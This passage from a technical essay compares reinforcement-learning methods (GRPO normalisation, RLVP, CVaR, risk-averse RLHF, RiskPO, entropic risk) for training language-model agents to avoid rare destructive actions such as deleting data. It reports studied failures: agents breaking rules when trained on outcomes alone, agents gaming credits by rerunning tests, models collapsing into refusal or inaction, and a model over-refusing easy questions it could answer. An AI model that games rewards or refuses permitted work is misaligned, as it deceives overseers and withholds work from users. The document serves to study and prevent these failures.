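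| | Backup exists (90% of groups) | No backup (10% of groups) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of deleting at once, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.80 |
| Advantage of deleting at once, without division | +0.05 | −5.45 | −0.50 |

When GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, it trains the agent to delete immediately, even if the penalty is 10,000. The division makes each group count about equally, so saving a little time in nine groups outweighs losing the data in one. If each run drew its own case, each group would contain a mix of cases and the result would be less extreme.

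Removing the division seems to do little harm in other respects. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing it improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, and changed little when they were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the improvement in agent training, which is that the division magnifies gradient noise for prompts whose rewards hardly vary.

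The division does, however, keep updates to a similar size. Without it, a deletion scored −100 in the first group has an advantage of −88, and that one run can dominate a batch. *ViRA* divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which preserves their ratios and changes only the length of the step. If that number comes from the batch's rewards, some of the old bias probably returns, because batches with a deletion will have a larger divisor than batches without one.

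### RLVP

Another option is to keep the penalty out of the task reward, as *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) does for agents that should follow certain rules even when breaking them would help with the task. Li works for Pine AI, whose agents make phone calls and handle customer service for users, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' spoken direction. Both facts make an independent replication more valuable.

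The paper starts from the variance of rewards in a group, since a group with no variance teaches nothing. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ a score for the path the agent took, and β the weight on that score. For R = O + βΦ,

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If all runs fail or all succeed, Var(O) and the covariance are zero, so any learning signal has to come from Φ. Li and Shi argue that penalties are a dependable source of variance early in training, because some runs will break a rule and others won't. Rewards for partial progress work only if some runs make partial progress. In one software-repair test, a 30-billion-parameter model made no partial progress in 156 runs.

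The covariance term is one reason not to simply add the two scores. If breaking a rule helps the agent succeed, the covariance is negative and can cancel the other terms. Suppose success has a reward of 1 and breaking a rule has a penalty of 1. If four runs succeed by breaking the rule and four fail without breaking it, every run has a total reward of 0, and the agent learns nothing from the group about the task or the rule.

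RLVP therefore uses two channels. The outcome channel compares whole runs, as in GRPO. In the path channel, a program checks each action against the state just before it, and a violation adds a penalty of −λ to only that action's tokens. In the disk-space example, the trainer would penalise the command that deletes the folder but not the harmless listing before it. RLVP normalises the two channels separately before combining them, so a large penalty can't erase the difference between success and failure. In the group of eight, the outcome channel gives +1 to each success and −1 to each failure, whatever the penalty is.

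However, separate normalisation doesn't restore the right penalty strength. If every violation incurs the same penalty λ and the trainer divides the path scores by their own standard deviation, λ cancels again. The penalty's strength then depends on the weight the trainer gives each channel when combining them. Methods covered later learn these weights during training.

The full recipe has three more parts. The path channel adds a credit of +β when the agent does something a rule requires, such as reading a file before overwriting it. A few scripted demonstrations show the required behaviour early in training, because the trainer can't reward behaviour the agent never tries. The trainer fades out the path scores once the agent reliably follows the rules.

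Li and Shi use a protected file to illustrate why demonstrations are needed. The agent must read an access list and request permission before writing to the file. If it doesn't, the write appears to succeed but does nothing. The untrained model never read the list, even when its prompt contained the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. A single demonstration raised success on held-out tasks to 100%.

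On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke the rules in nearly every run, while agents trained with the full method almost never did and still solved the tasks. The more realistic test used TerminalBench, where an agent types shell commands in a container and the rules flag actions such as deleting files recursively or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B five times with each method.

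| | RLVP | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The agents took about three times as many productive actions, so they didn't avoid violations by giving up. But both versions failed roughly nine tasks in ten, so it is unclear whether the penalty would work as well on an agent that often succeeds and might increase its reward by taking a destructive shortcut. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation. The violation count also doesn't measure how severe the damage is, and it presumably comes from the same kind of rules as the penalty. If so, a Python script that deletes a folder without triggering those rules would be neither penalized nor counted.

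They also trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on software bugs that it could almost never fix. With the outcome reward alone, its behaviour didn't change, as the variance formula predicts. With the path channel, it ran 7.6 tests per episode in one training run and 12.9 in the other, made fewer untested edits and repeated fewer failed commands, but still fixed essentially no bugs. They acknowledge that the rise in tests is partly a direct result of rewarding the agent for running them. The fall in penalised behaviour is better evidence of the channel's effect.

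Credits can also encourage actions that earn reward without helping with the task. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an agent could satisfy a requirement to test and retry by running the same test command several times. To discourage this, its trainer scores each tool call either −1 or 0 and gives separate positive rewards for the task.

### The collapse into inaction

An agent can avoid every penalty for destructive actions by doing nothing, so doing nothing is the best policy when the penalty is the only training signal. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They tested it on theorem proving, where a program checks each proof step, using a 30-billion-parameter model and three training runs per method. When the only signal was a penalty for invalid steps, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. When they added a credit for progress, one run recovered completely but the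 other two remained collapsed. All the methods without a penalty kept working.

Their first design rule is to penalise specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, since an agent penalised for unproductive steps can most easily avoid the penalty by doing nothing. They also require the outcome reward to remain the main reason to act, and each penalty to come with a credit for the acceptable alternative. Finally, the agent must be able to reach that alternative early in training, and neither the penalty nor the credit should be easy to game.

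These rules narrow the problem but don't remove it. On an airline customer-service benchmark, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making the risky calls, and the agent collapsed within a few iterations. Rules based on the airline's policy and faded out early avoided the collapse. On average, though, they did no better than the plain outcome reward, because they specified which changes were allowed but not which one the customer wanted. A ban on dropping databases should be safer than these rules, since most tasks don't require dropping one and the agent still has plenty to do.

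False alarms can be just as harmful. In another customer-service test, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li and Shi replaced the rules with a judge, the same model reviewing its own actions. The judge caught every violation but wrongly flagged some permitted actions. With rules, the agent averaged 0.38 violations per episode and a success rate of 0.33 across three runs that varied widely. With the judge, it averaged 0.94 violations and solved no tasks. A frozen copy of the judge did no better, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to the judge's false-positive rate of about 6%.

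Even with a perfect detector and a correctly set penalty, an inexperienced agent may earn more reward by doing nothing. Suppose it succeeds in 20% of runs, for a reward of 1, and destroys data in 5%, for a penalty of 10. Its average reward is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, compared with 0 for doing nothing. But an agent that stops acting also stops producing the runs from which it could learn to act safely. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool calls early in training can have this effect.

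Che and colleagues found that the reward signal from hard questions can make a model refuse easy ones too. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions for which answering everything would lose points on average, so the sensible policy was to answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

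Refusal spread because the model uses shared parameters to decide whether to answer. It was also hard to undo. If the model answers with probability P, the gradient that could change P contains the factor P(1 − P), which is close to zero once the model nearly always refuses. The gradient of the KL term, which should pull the model back towards its original behaviour, contains the same factor. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and kept refusing for about 6,000 steps before recovering. As refusals increase, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer watching the training curve would see an improvement.

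These runs used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so removing that division doesn't prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues instead recommend making the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and applying the refusal threshold only after deployment. The equivalent for an agent might be to attempt every task in a sandbox and report how likely its plan is to cause damage, but they didn't test agents.

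Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that is already good, or starting with a small penalty for collisions and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Raising the penalty gradually would have little effect with GRPO's division, because a group with two distinct rewards gives the same update at any penalty. Li and Shi's schedule instead removes the path scores at the end. That may work for habits such as reading a file before changing it. It is riskier for destructive shortcuts that raise the success rate, because any training after the penalty is removed would reward them again.

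Some developers respond to inaction by reducing the penalties. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to write social-media posts about news articles. They penalised it separately for copying the prompt, repeating itself and similar faults. Several penalties could apply to the same post and outweigh the positive rewards, which were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model began echoing simple, familiar text, including its own instructions, which the paper calls "ultra-safe" behaviour. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the total penalty to at most half of a typical positive reward.

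This is an account of one project without a controlled comparison, and its figures conflict, since it gives a combined penalty of −0.85 both as the level that caused the trouble and as the level after the cut. The advice may still suit clumsy writing, where a fault does little harm, but it sets the penalty for destructive actions far too low. If a success earns 1 and destroying data loses 0.5, an agent that destroys data in 60% of its runs and succeeds in the other 40% still scores higher on average than one that does nothing.

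## Training on the worst share of outcomes

A trainer can maximise CVaR, the average reward over the worst share α of runs, instead of adjusting the penalty. This objective requires a different gradient, and estimates of that gradient from small groups of rollouts are poor.

### The CVaR gradient

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses CVaR as the largest value that η − (1/α) E[(η − R)₊] can take as η varies. Let ∇log p(τ) be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make rollout τ more likely. For a fixed η, the policy affects only the expectation, and the gradient of E[(η − R)₊] is E[(η − R)₊ ∇log p(τ)]. The best η shifts as the policy changes, but the expression is flat in η at its maximum, so a small shift makes no difference. The maximum lies at q, the quantile at level α, which gives

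∇CVaR(α) = E[w ∇log p(τ)], where w = −(q − R)₊ / α

A run that scores q or more has a weight of zero. A run below q has a negative weight in proportion to how far below it scored. (With discrete rewards, the formula fails only where several values of η tie for the maximum.)

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived this gradient for continuous rewards by differentiating the tail average directly, and used it to train a Tetris controller. They warn against the shortcut of applying the ordinary policy gradient to only the worst runs. Subtracting any constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged in risk-neutral training, but in the CVaR gradient the constant has to be q. If a developer adds 100 to every reward, the ranking of policies stays the same, but a deletion scored −10 now scores 90, and the shortcut would make it more likely.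 Tamar and colleagues show that the error from leaving out q can be arbitrarily large.

### The estimate from one group

To estimate the gradient from G rollouts, their method sorts the rewards and sets q to the one in position αG, rounded up. It then averages the weighted directions over the group. The table shows the weights before averaging for the earlier group of eight, which had four successes (reward 1), three harmless failures (0) and one deletion (−10).

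| α | q | Success | Harmless failure | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | −1.67 | −18.33 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| 10% | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 100%, each weight is the reward minus 1, so this is risk-neutral training with a constant subtracted from the reward. At 25%, q is the second-lowest reward, which is 0, and only the deletion has a nonzero weight. Making the deletion less likely makes all the other behaviour more likely, including harmless failures as well as successes.

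At 10%, even the deletion has no weight, because the threshold is the lowest reward in the group and no run can score below it. The same happens in every group unless α is greater than 1/G. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that α is often between 1% and 5%. Groups would need more than 100 runs at 1% and more than 20 at 5%.

Tied rewards can also make every weight zero. At α = 25%, this happens if two of the eight runs delete data, because the two lowest rewards are then both −10. A bigger group wouldn't help an agent that deletes data in 30% of its runs, because its CVaR at 25% stays at −10 until the deletion rate falls below 25%. Grading deletions by severity would break some of these ties, since the worst deletion would then score below the others.

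### Blindness to success

Suppose instead that the run with the deletion had failed harmlessly. The group would then have four successes and four failures, and GRPO would give each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. With CVaR at α = 25%, q and every weight would be 0, so the agent would learn nothing from its four successes.

Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They trace it to a "tail barrier", a stretch of identical rewards at the bottom of the distribution. If the barrier is wider than α, small changes to the policy can't affect CVaR, and training stalls. Theorists had often overlooked the problem because they assumed continuous rewards.

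Their main example is a maze in which the short route to the goal passes through a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. Meeting the guard subtracts a random number of points, 32 on average, while reaching the goal adds 16. The short route has the highest average return, and the long route has the best CVaR. But early in training, about 90% of runs reach neither the goal nor the guard, and all of these receive the same low return. The worst 5% of runs therefore never include one that took the long route successfully, so standard CVaR training doesn't teach the agent to take it.

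Large batches don't solve this. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the barrier covers a share β of runs, the probability of escaping within n updates of N runs each is at most n exp(−2N(β − α)²). With α = 5%, β = 25% and 400 runs per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

Small groups can make a non-zero weight more likely because their estimates of q are noisy. Suppose an agent never deletes anything and either succeeds or fails harmlessly. In a group of eight at α = 25%, some weight is non-zero only if exactly one run fails. That happens in about 3% of groups if the agent succeeds half the time, and in 38% if it succeeds 90% of the time. So the problem is worst for an agent that still fails often, which has the most to learn.

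CVaR training can therefore lead to the inaction described in the previous section. An agent that succeeds in 70% of its runs and fails harmlessly in the rest has a CVaR of 0 at α = 25%, the same as an agent that does nothing.

### Annealing, harder conditions and capped returns

Greenberg and colleagues start training at α = 100% and gradually lower α to its target. In the group of eight, the weights would move down the rows of the table, so the agent would learn to do the task before the updates concentrated on deletions. The schedule would have to stop above 12.5%, because the group estimate is zero there.

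The full method combines this schedule with a sampler that learns which conditions produce bad outcomes and creates them more often. In the maze, for example, it can make the guard more common. The trainer then reweights the runs to correct for the change. If the sampler could draw directly from the worst share α of outcomes, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall by at least a factor of 1/α. The method learned the long route through the maze. In simulated driving, it kept a safe distance from the car ahead, while the risk-neutral driver had an accident and the standard CVaR driver stayed too far back. For a language-model agent, the equivalent might be a sandbox in which backups are missing more often than usual.

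*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that such a sampler needs at least partial control over the environment's randomness. It also describes a 2024 method that mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, which works mainly when both kinds of policy would take the same action in most situations. Tool use may often meet this condition, because a cautious agent and a reckless one would both list folders and read logs, and would differ mainly in what they did just before deleting something.

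*Return Capping* (2025) trains on every run but caps returns at a threshold. This can work because the term (η − R)₊ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula equals η − min(R, η). For a fixed η, maximising the formula is therefore the same as maximising the average capped return, min(R, η). The right cap is the quantile of the best policy's returns, which the trainer doesn't know in advance.

For an agent with only three possible rewards, capping the reward has the same effect as increasing the penalty for a deletion. With a cap of 0.1, a success earns 0.1, a harmless failure 0 and a deletion −10. Multiplying these rewards by ten gives 1, 0 and −100, so training with the cap is equivalent to risk-neutral training with a deletion penalty of 100.

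By the same argument, the policy with the best CVaR also has the highest average reward if it succeeds in more than 1 − α of its runs. Its α-quantile is then 1, the highest possible reward, so the cap changes nothing. This is why CVaR at 10% ranked policy B higher, even though B destroyed data once in 200 runs. B failed in only 1% of runs overall. For a reliable agent, CVaR can select a different policy than the mean does only if α is below the overall failure rate, including harmless failures.

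### Risk-averse RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward model that predicts people's preferences. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts CVaR training to RLHF. In each iteration, the trainer samples a batch of prompts, generates one completion for each and scores them. At first it trains on the whole batch. After a set number of iterations, it starts to discard the highest-scoring completions, and the share it keeps falls at a constant rate until it reaches α. With a batch of 100 and α = 20%, it would end up training on the 20 lowest-scoring completions. The researchers started from a model they had fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that good completions were common from the beginning.

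The paper gives a gradient formula that subtracts the quantile, but the practical algorithm runs PPO on the selected completions, and PPO compares each one with the critic's prediction. Tamar and colleagues' argument implies that this won't generally follow the CVaR gradient. A completion in the lowest fifth may still be better than the critic predicted for a hostile prompt. PPO will then make it more likely, even though its CVaR weight would be zero or negative. This may help in practice, because the model still gets some positive examples after the easy prompts are dropped.

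In the tests, models had to continue film reviews positively and toxic comments without toxicity. Each score in the table is an average over the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher is better. GPT-2 has 117 million parameters and GPT-J has 6 billion. The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task | Model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
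| Film reviews | GPT-J (one run) | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation between runs, but the sentiment gain is less certain. The risk-averse GPT-2 was slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, with its perplexity rising from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering α from 40% to 20% increased both the reward and the perplexity.

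These results are about difficult prompts. The trainer sorts completions across a batch of different prompts, so the lowest scores come largely from prompts that were already negative or toxic, and the evaluation averages over such prompts too. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the trained model continues by calling the acting fantastic. This continuation scores well on sentiment, but it doesn't show that the model is less likely to produce a rare, terrible answer to an ordinary prompt, which would be more like an agent that occasionally deletes a database.

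The risk-averse model also did better than ordinary RLHF across the whole range of prompts in the film-review and Jigsaw tests. If both methods had fully optimised their objectives, ordinary RLHF should have had the higher average. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from more updates on informative examples rather than from trading average performance for safety.

### One model for many values of α

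Liu and colleagues train a language model that takes α as an input. They use a second network to predict the threshold η from the prompt and α, instead of using a sorted batch. Training lowers the threshold if more than a share α of the responses score below it, and raises it if fewer do. The language model is then updated based on the shortfall (η − R)₊/α.

A learned threshold avoids the limit on group size because it doesn't depend on the lowest reward in the current group. Suppose an agent usually succeeds at a task, so the threshold for α = 10% has settled near 1. In a group with seven successes and one deletion, the deletion would get a weight of −(1 + 10)/0.1 = −110, whereas a threshold taken from the group would give it a weight of zero.

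When Liu and colleagues trained separate models for each α, their gradient method beat the tail selection of risk-averse RLHF in most comparisons. They suggest that hard selection is the weaker approach, and the missing quantile may be part of the reason.

The researchers trained the single model on five values of α from 10% to 90% and tested it on values in between. They tried supplying α by writing it into the prompt, adjusting the final layer, or adjusting the attention layers. Writing it into the prompt worked worst, and adjusting the attention layers added only about 1% more parameters. The next table compares the attention version with models trained by risk-averse RLHF, using the CVaR of harmlessness and sentiment scores at two test levels. All the models have 70 million parameters.

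| Model | Harmlessness, α = 20% | Harmlessness, α = 80% | Sentiment, α = 20% | Sentiment, α = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model for all α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matched the models trained for each test level. When another language model judged safety, it chose the separately trained models in 49% to 56% of comparisons. On harmlessness, there was little reason to adjust α. The model trained at 10% did better than the one trained at 90% even when the test covered the worst 80% of responses, so focusing on the tail did not visibly hurt performance. The sentiment results show the expected trade-off, but their standard deviations were around 0.2 to 0.26, larger than any difference in the last column.

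### RiskPO

Ren and colleagues apply tail weighting to reasoning problems, where a checker gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1. Their aim is to stop GRPO from concentrating on questions that the model already answers well. RiskPO maximises what they call mixed value at risk. With their default settings, it is

1.5 ∫₀^0.2 q(u) du + ∫₀.₂^0.8 q(u) du

The lowest 20% of scores get a weight of 1.5, the next 60% get a weight of 1, and the top 20% get a weight of 0. Dividing these weights by 0.9, so that they average 1, gives a spectral risk measure.

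A single answer scores only 0 or 1, so quantiles of individual scores carry little information. RiskPO therefore groups questions in fives. The model answers each question ten times, and the trainer shuffles the answers into ten bundles, each with one answer to each of the five questions. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5, and all five answers in it get the same advantage.

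The trainer maintains running estimates of the 20% and 80% quantiles of bundle scores. After each batch, it lowers an estimate if too many bundles scored below it and raises it if too few did. Suppose the estimates are 1 and 4. Bundles that score 4 or 5 then get an advantage of 0, and scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 get −1, −2, −3 and −4.5. No bundle gets a positive advantage, so the model learns only from differences in how strongly training lowers the probability of its answers.

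Ren and colleagues argue that bundling provides a signal even when all ten answers to a question are wrong. Bundling does make the update nonzero, but the ten advantages differ only because of the other questions in the bundles. They don't show which wrong answer was closer to being right, so their effect should largely cancel out over many shuffles. A question that the model answers correctly once in ten attempts does provide useful information.

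The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The first column of results is the average accuracy on six hard mathematics benchmarks, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. MATH is an easier set of mathematics problems. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and Geometry3K combines text with diagrams. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with several engineering changes.

| Method | Six hard benchmarks | MATH | LiveCodeBench | Geometry3K |
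|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.41% | 54.3% | 25.8% | 53.7% |
| DAPO | 43.87% | 55.2% | 26.2% | 54.3% |
| RiskPO | 46.65% | 56.2% | 26.8% | 54.5% |

RiskPO's lead over DAPO on the hard benchmarks is less impressive than it looks. Across the two years of AIME, with 30 problems each, RiskPO solved three more problems than DAPO, and those three account for about 60% of the difference between the averages. The other gains are small, and the paper's benchmark tables don't show how much results vary between training runs.

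Bundling seems to matter more than the risk measure. Averaged over MATH and another easy set, RiskPO scored 68.25% with bundles of five and 65.80% without bundling, below GRPO's 66.55%. RiskPO scored 67.20% without the extra weight on the lowest fifth, while still ignoring the top fifth. With bundles of ten, the score fell to 66.65%, which Ren and colleagues attribute to too many answers sharing one advantage.

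The RiskPO paper also predicts that tail weighting will keep the model's answers more varied, and proves this under assumptions about how confident a model is on easy and hard questions. In training, the spread of the model's choices (its entropy) stayed well above GRPO's, while a risk-seeking version lost variety quickly and stopped improving sooner. RiskPO's advantage over GRPO was also larger when the model had 8 or 16 attempts at each problem.

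These gains are not evidence of safer behaviour, because RiskPO's tail consists of hard questions. If an agent were rewarded only for completing its task, its harmful failures would count no more than its harmless ones.

With a penalty of −10 for deletions, RiskPO would at least put deletions in the tail, but it would also penalize the other four runs in the bundle. Under the thresholds above, a bundle with one deletion and four successes scores −6, and every run in it gets an advantage of −13.5. Shuffling would average out this error over many deletions, but an agent that deletes data once in 200 runs produces few deletions.

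### CVaR inside GRPO

The experiments described so far used games, simulated control, text generation and reasoning problems, but none used a language model that calls tools. The simplest way to try CVaR on such an agent might be to use the CVaR weights as the rewards in an existing GRPO trainer. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general recipe for this.

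The average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so an even mixture of two policies has the average of their mean rewards, but CVaR is not linear. At α = 50%, a policy that always scores 0 has a CVaR of 0 and one that always scores 1 has a CVaR of 1, but an even mixture of the two has a CVaR of 0 rather than 0.5. Non-linear GRPO handles such objectives by replacing the reward with the functional derivative, which is how much the objective would change if the policy gave slightly more probability to a particular response. It estimates this derivative from the sampled group. For CVaR, the derivative is −(q − R)₊/α, apart from a constant. Takakura and colleagues therefore describe an earlier CVaR method, CPPO, as a special case. Their main experiments instead optimised the quality of the best of several responses.

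Their proof that training converges to the best policy doesn't cover CVaR, because the proof requires a concave objective, meaning that a mixture of policies scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores. CVaR has the opposite property, convexity, both in the example above and in general, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula takes a maximum over expressions that are linear in the probabilities. Training on a convex objective can get stuck at a poor policy, as happened in the maze.

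The recipe also keeps GRPO's normalisation, which removes information about severity from any group with only two distinct rewards. CVaR weights can reduce a group with more varied rewards to two values. In the group of eight at α = 25%, the substituted rewards are −40 for the deletion and 0 for all the others, so the deletion gets an advantage of −2.65 however bad it was. The normalisation also cancels the factor 1/α, so α matters only through its effect on q.

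Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives −35 for the deletion and +5 for each of the others. These values still reflect how severe the deletion was, but a harmless failure gets as much credit as a success. Averaging CVaR with the mean reward, which gives another spectral risk measure, would give a success more credit. With equal weights, a success gets 3.375, a harmless failure 2.875 and the deletion −22.125. The agent would then have some reason to finish the task even in a group where nothing went badly wrong.

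## Exponential weighting of bad outcomes

Unlike CVaR, the entropic risk measure, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], has no cut-off, and with a negative β its weights grow exponentially as rewards fall.

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much this can matter. At each step, an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or take a risk for a reward of 1. Each risk has a 1% chance of putting the agent permanently in a state with a reward of −10 per step. Rewards lose 10% of their value with every step of delay, so entering that state is worth −100. On average, taking the risk is worth 0.92 and waiting one step is worth 0.83, so a risk-neutral agent takes the risk. Under a mildly risk-averse exponential objective, taking the risk is worth −47.6, because the exponential multiplies the 1% chance by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which far outweighs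 the other 99%.

### The entropic advantage

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its contents divided by the contents. The gradient of E[exp(βR)] is E[exp(βR) ∇log p(τ)], so the gradient of the entropic risk measure is

E[ (1/β) × exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)] × ∇log p(τ) ]

Since ∇log p(τ) averages to zero, the trainer can subtract 1/β from the weight without changing the average gradient, which makes the estimate less noisy. Replacing the remaining expectation with the group's mean gives the advantage

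Âᵢ = (1/β) ( exp(βRᵢ) / mean exp(βR) − 1 )

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula in a method called RS-GRPO. A GRPO trainer already has the rewards for each group, so only the few lines that turn them into advantages need to change. The clipping and the masking of tool output stay the same. When β is close to zero, the formula gives the reward minus the group mean.

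Jiang and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Anyone copying the method should do the same, because in a group with only two distinct rewards, that division would cancel the effect of β completely. Positive values of β are risk-seeking in RS-GRPO but risk-averse in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the formula has a minus sign in front of β.

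### Seeking risk in order to explore

Jiang and colleagues use a positive β. They argue that ordinary training makes a model better at the solutions it already tends to produce and less likely to try others. To measure this, they compare pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right.

The trainer samples 16 answers to each question and rewards each right answer with 1 and each wrong one with 0. If only one answer is right, subtracting the mean reward gives it an advantage of 0.94, while the entropic formula with β = 2 gives it 2.14. If only one answer is wrong, the entropic formula changes its advantage from −0.94 to −0.43. Training therefore concentrates on questions that the model rarely solves.

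The first test was a toy problem with 100 possible actions. The policy started out concentrated on an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1. It found the best action only when β was at least 4, and otherwise stayed at 0.6. Ordinary training can provably make the best action less likely if a second-best action is common and scores above average. A large enough β prevents this, but raising it further slows learning.

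The main experiments covered six mathematics benchmarks and five language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average results at β = 2 for three of the models.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, untrained | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% | 21.3% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 28.7% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
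| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% | 30.3% | 38.4% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

The pass@32 gains appear across models and training sets. This consistency is more convincing than any single figure, because five of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each. With more than 256 attempts, several GRPO-trained models did worse than the untrained model. RS-GRPO with β = 8 fixed this for some models but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Another method designed for pass@k reached 51.0% at pass@32 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, higher than RS-GRPO, but only 26.2% at pass@1.

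Jiang and colleagues compared β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models and recommended 2 as the best compromise. They also tried starting with a high β and lowering it, and using a higher β for harder questions, but neither improved pass@1 over a fixed β of 2.

The extra exploration made the model less reliable on easy problems. About 3% of problems went from always solved under GRPO to only usually solved under RS-GRPO, and 1% went the other way. That may be an acceptable tradeoff in mathematics, where a wrong answer does no damage, but an agent with access to a database needs to be reliable on easy tasks.

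### Why risk aversion can also help exploration

Ren and colleagues claim that risk-averse training prevents premature overconfidence and lets a model solve more problems. This looks like the opposite claim, but the two are compatible because they concern the tails of different distributions.

Suppose a model solves a hard question in 1 of 16 attempts and an easy one in 15 of 16. Jiang and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so the one right answer to the hard question is in the upper tail, and a risk-seeking objective gives it extra weight. Ren and colleagues pool scores from different questions, so scores on hard questions fall in the lower tail, where a risk-averse objective gives them extra weight. Both methods shift training emphasis from the easy question to the hard one.

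Reversing either method should therefore make results worse. With β = −2, the one right answer to the hard question would get an advantage of only 0.43. A risk-seeking objective on pooled scores would favour easy questions, which fits Ren and colleagues' finding that a risk-seeking version of their method soon lost variety. However, this explanation comes from the formulas, not from a direct comparison of the two methods.

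A developer who adopted RS-GRPO to help an agent explore would largely cancel any penalty for deletions in the same reward. Suppose a group of eight attempts has four successes (reward 1), three harmless failures (0) and one deletion (−10). With β = 2, each success gets an advantage of +0.41, each harmless failure −0.38 and the deletion −0.50. The deletion would still get −0.50 if its reward were −10,000.

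### Reversing the sign

With β = −1, exp(βR) is 0.37 for a success, 1 for a harmless failure and about 22,026 for the deletion. The deletion contributes more than 99.9% of the group's total, so its value is almost eight times the mean. Its advantage is therefore −7.00, while successes and harmless failures get about +1.00.

In a group of G runs, no exponential can be more than G times the mean, because the mean includes it. The advantage therefore can't fall below −(G − 1)/|β|, which is −7 here. Once a deletion is bad enough to reach this limit, a lower score doesn't change the advantages. Apart from their scale, they are then the same as GRPO's for a group with one bad run and seven equally good ones, so the objective only separates the worst run from the rest. If two runs delete data and score −10 and −20, the −10 run gets an advantage of +1.00, the same as a successful run.

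The limit comes from the small sample, not from the entropic risk measure itself. For policy B, which deletes data once in 200 runs, the exact advantage of a deletion at β = −1 is about −198. Comparing each run with the mean of the other runs removes the limit, and *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) does this with positive β. In the group of eight with β = −1, however, this comparison would give the deletion an advantage of about −34,000, enough to outweigh everything else in the batch.

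The entropic objective separates successes from harmless failures much better in groups without a deletion. If four runs succeed and four fail harmlessly, β = −1 gives each success +0.46 and each failure −0.46, whereas CVaR at 25% gives all eight runs zero. Most groups from a fairly reliable agent contain no deletion, so the agent can still learn its task from them. In these groups, the entropic objective avoids the blindness to success that occurs in CVaR training.

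### Choosing β

A smaller β lets the agent learn about its task even from the group with the deletion. The last column shows the deletion's advantage if its reward were −100 instead of −10.

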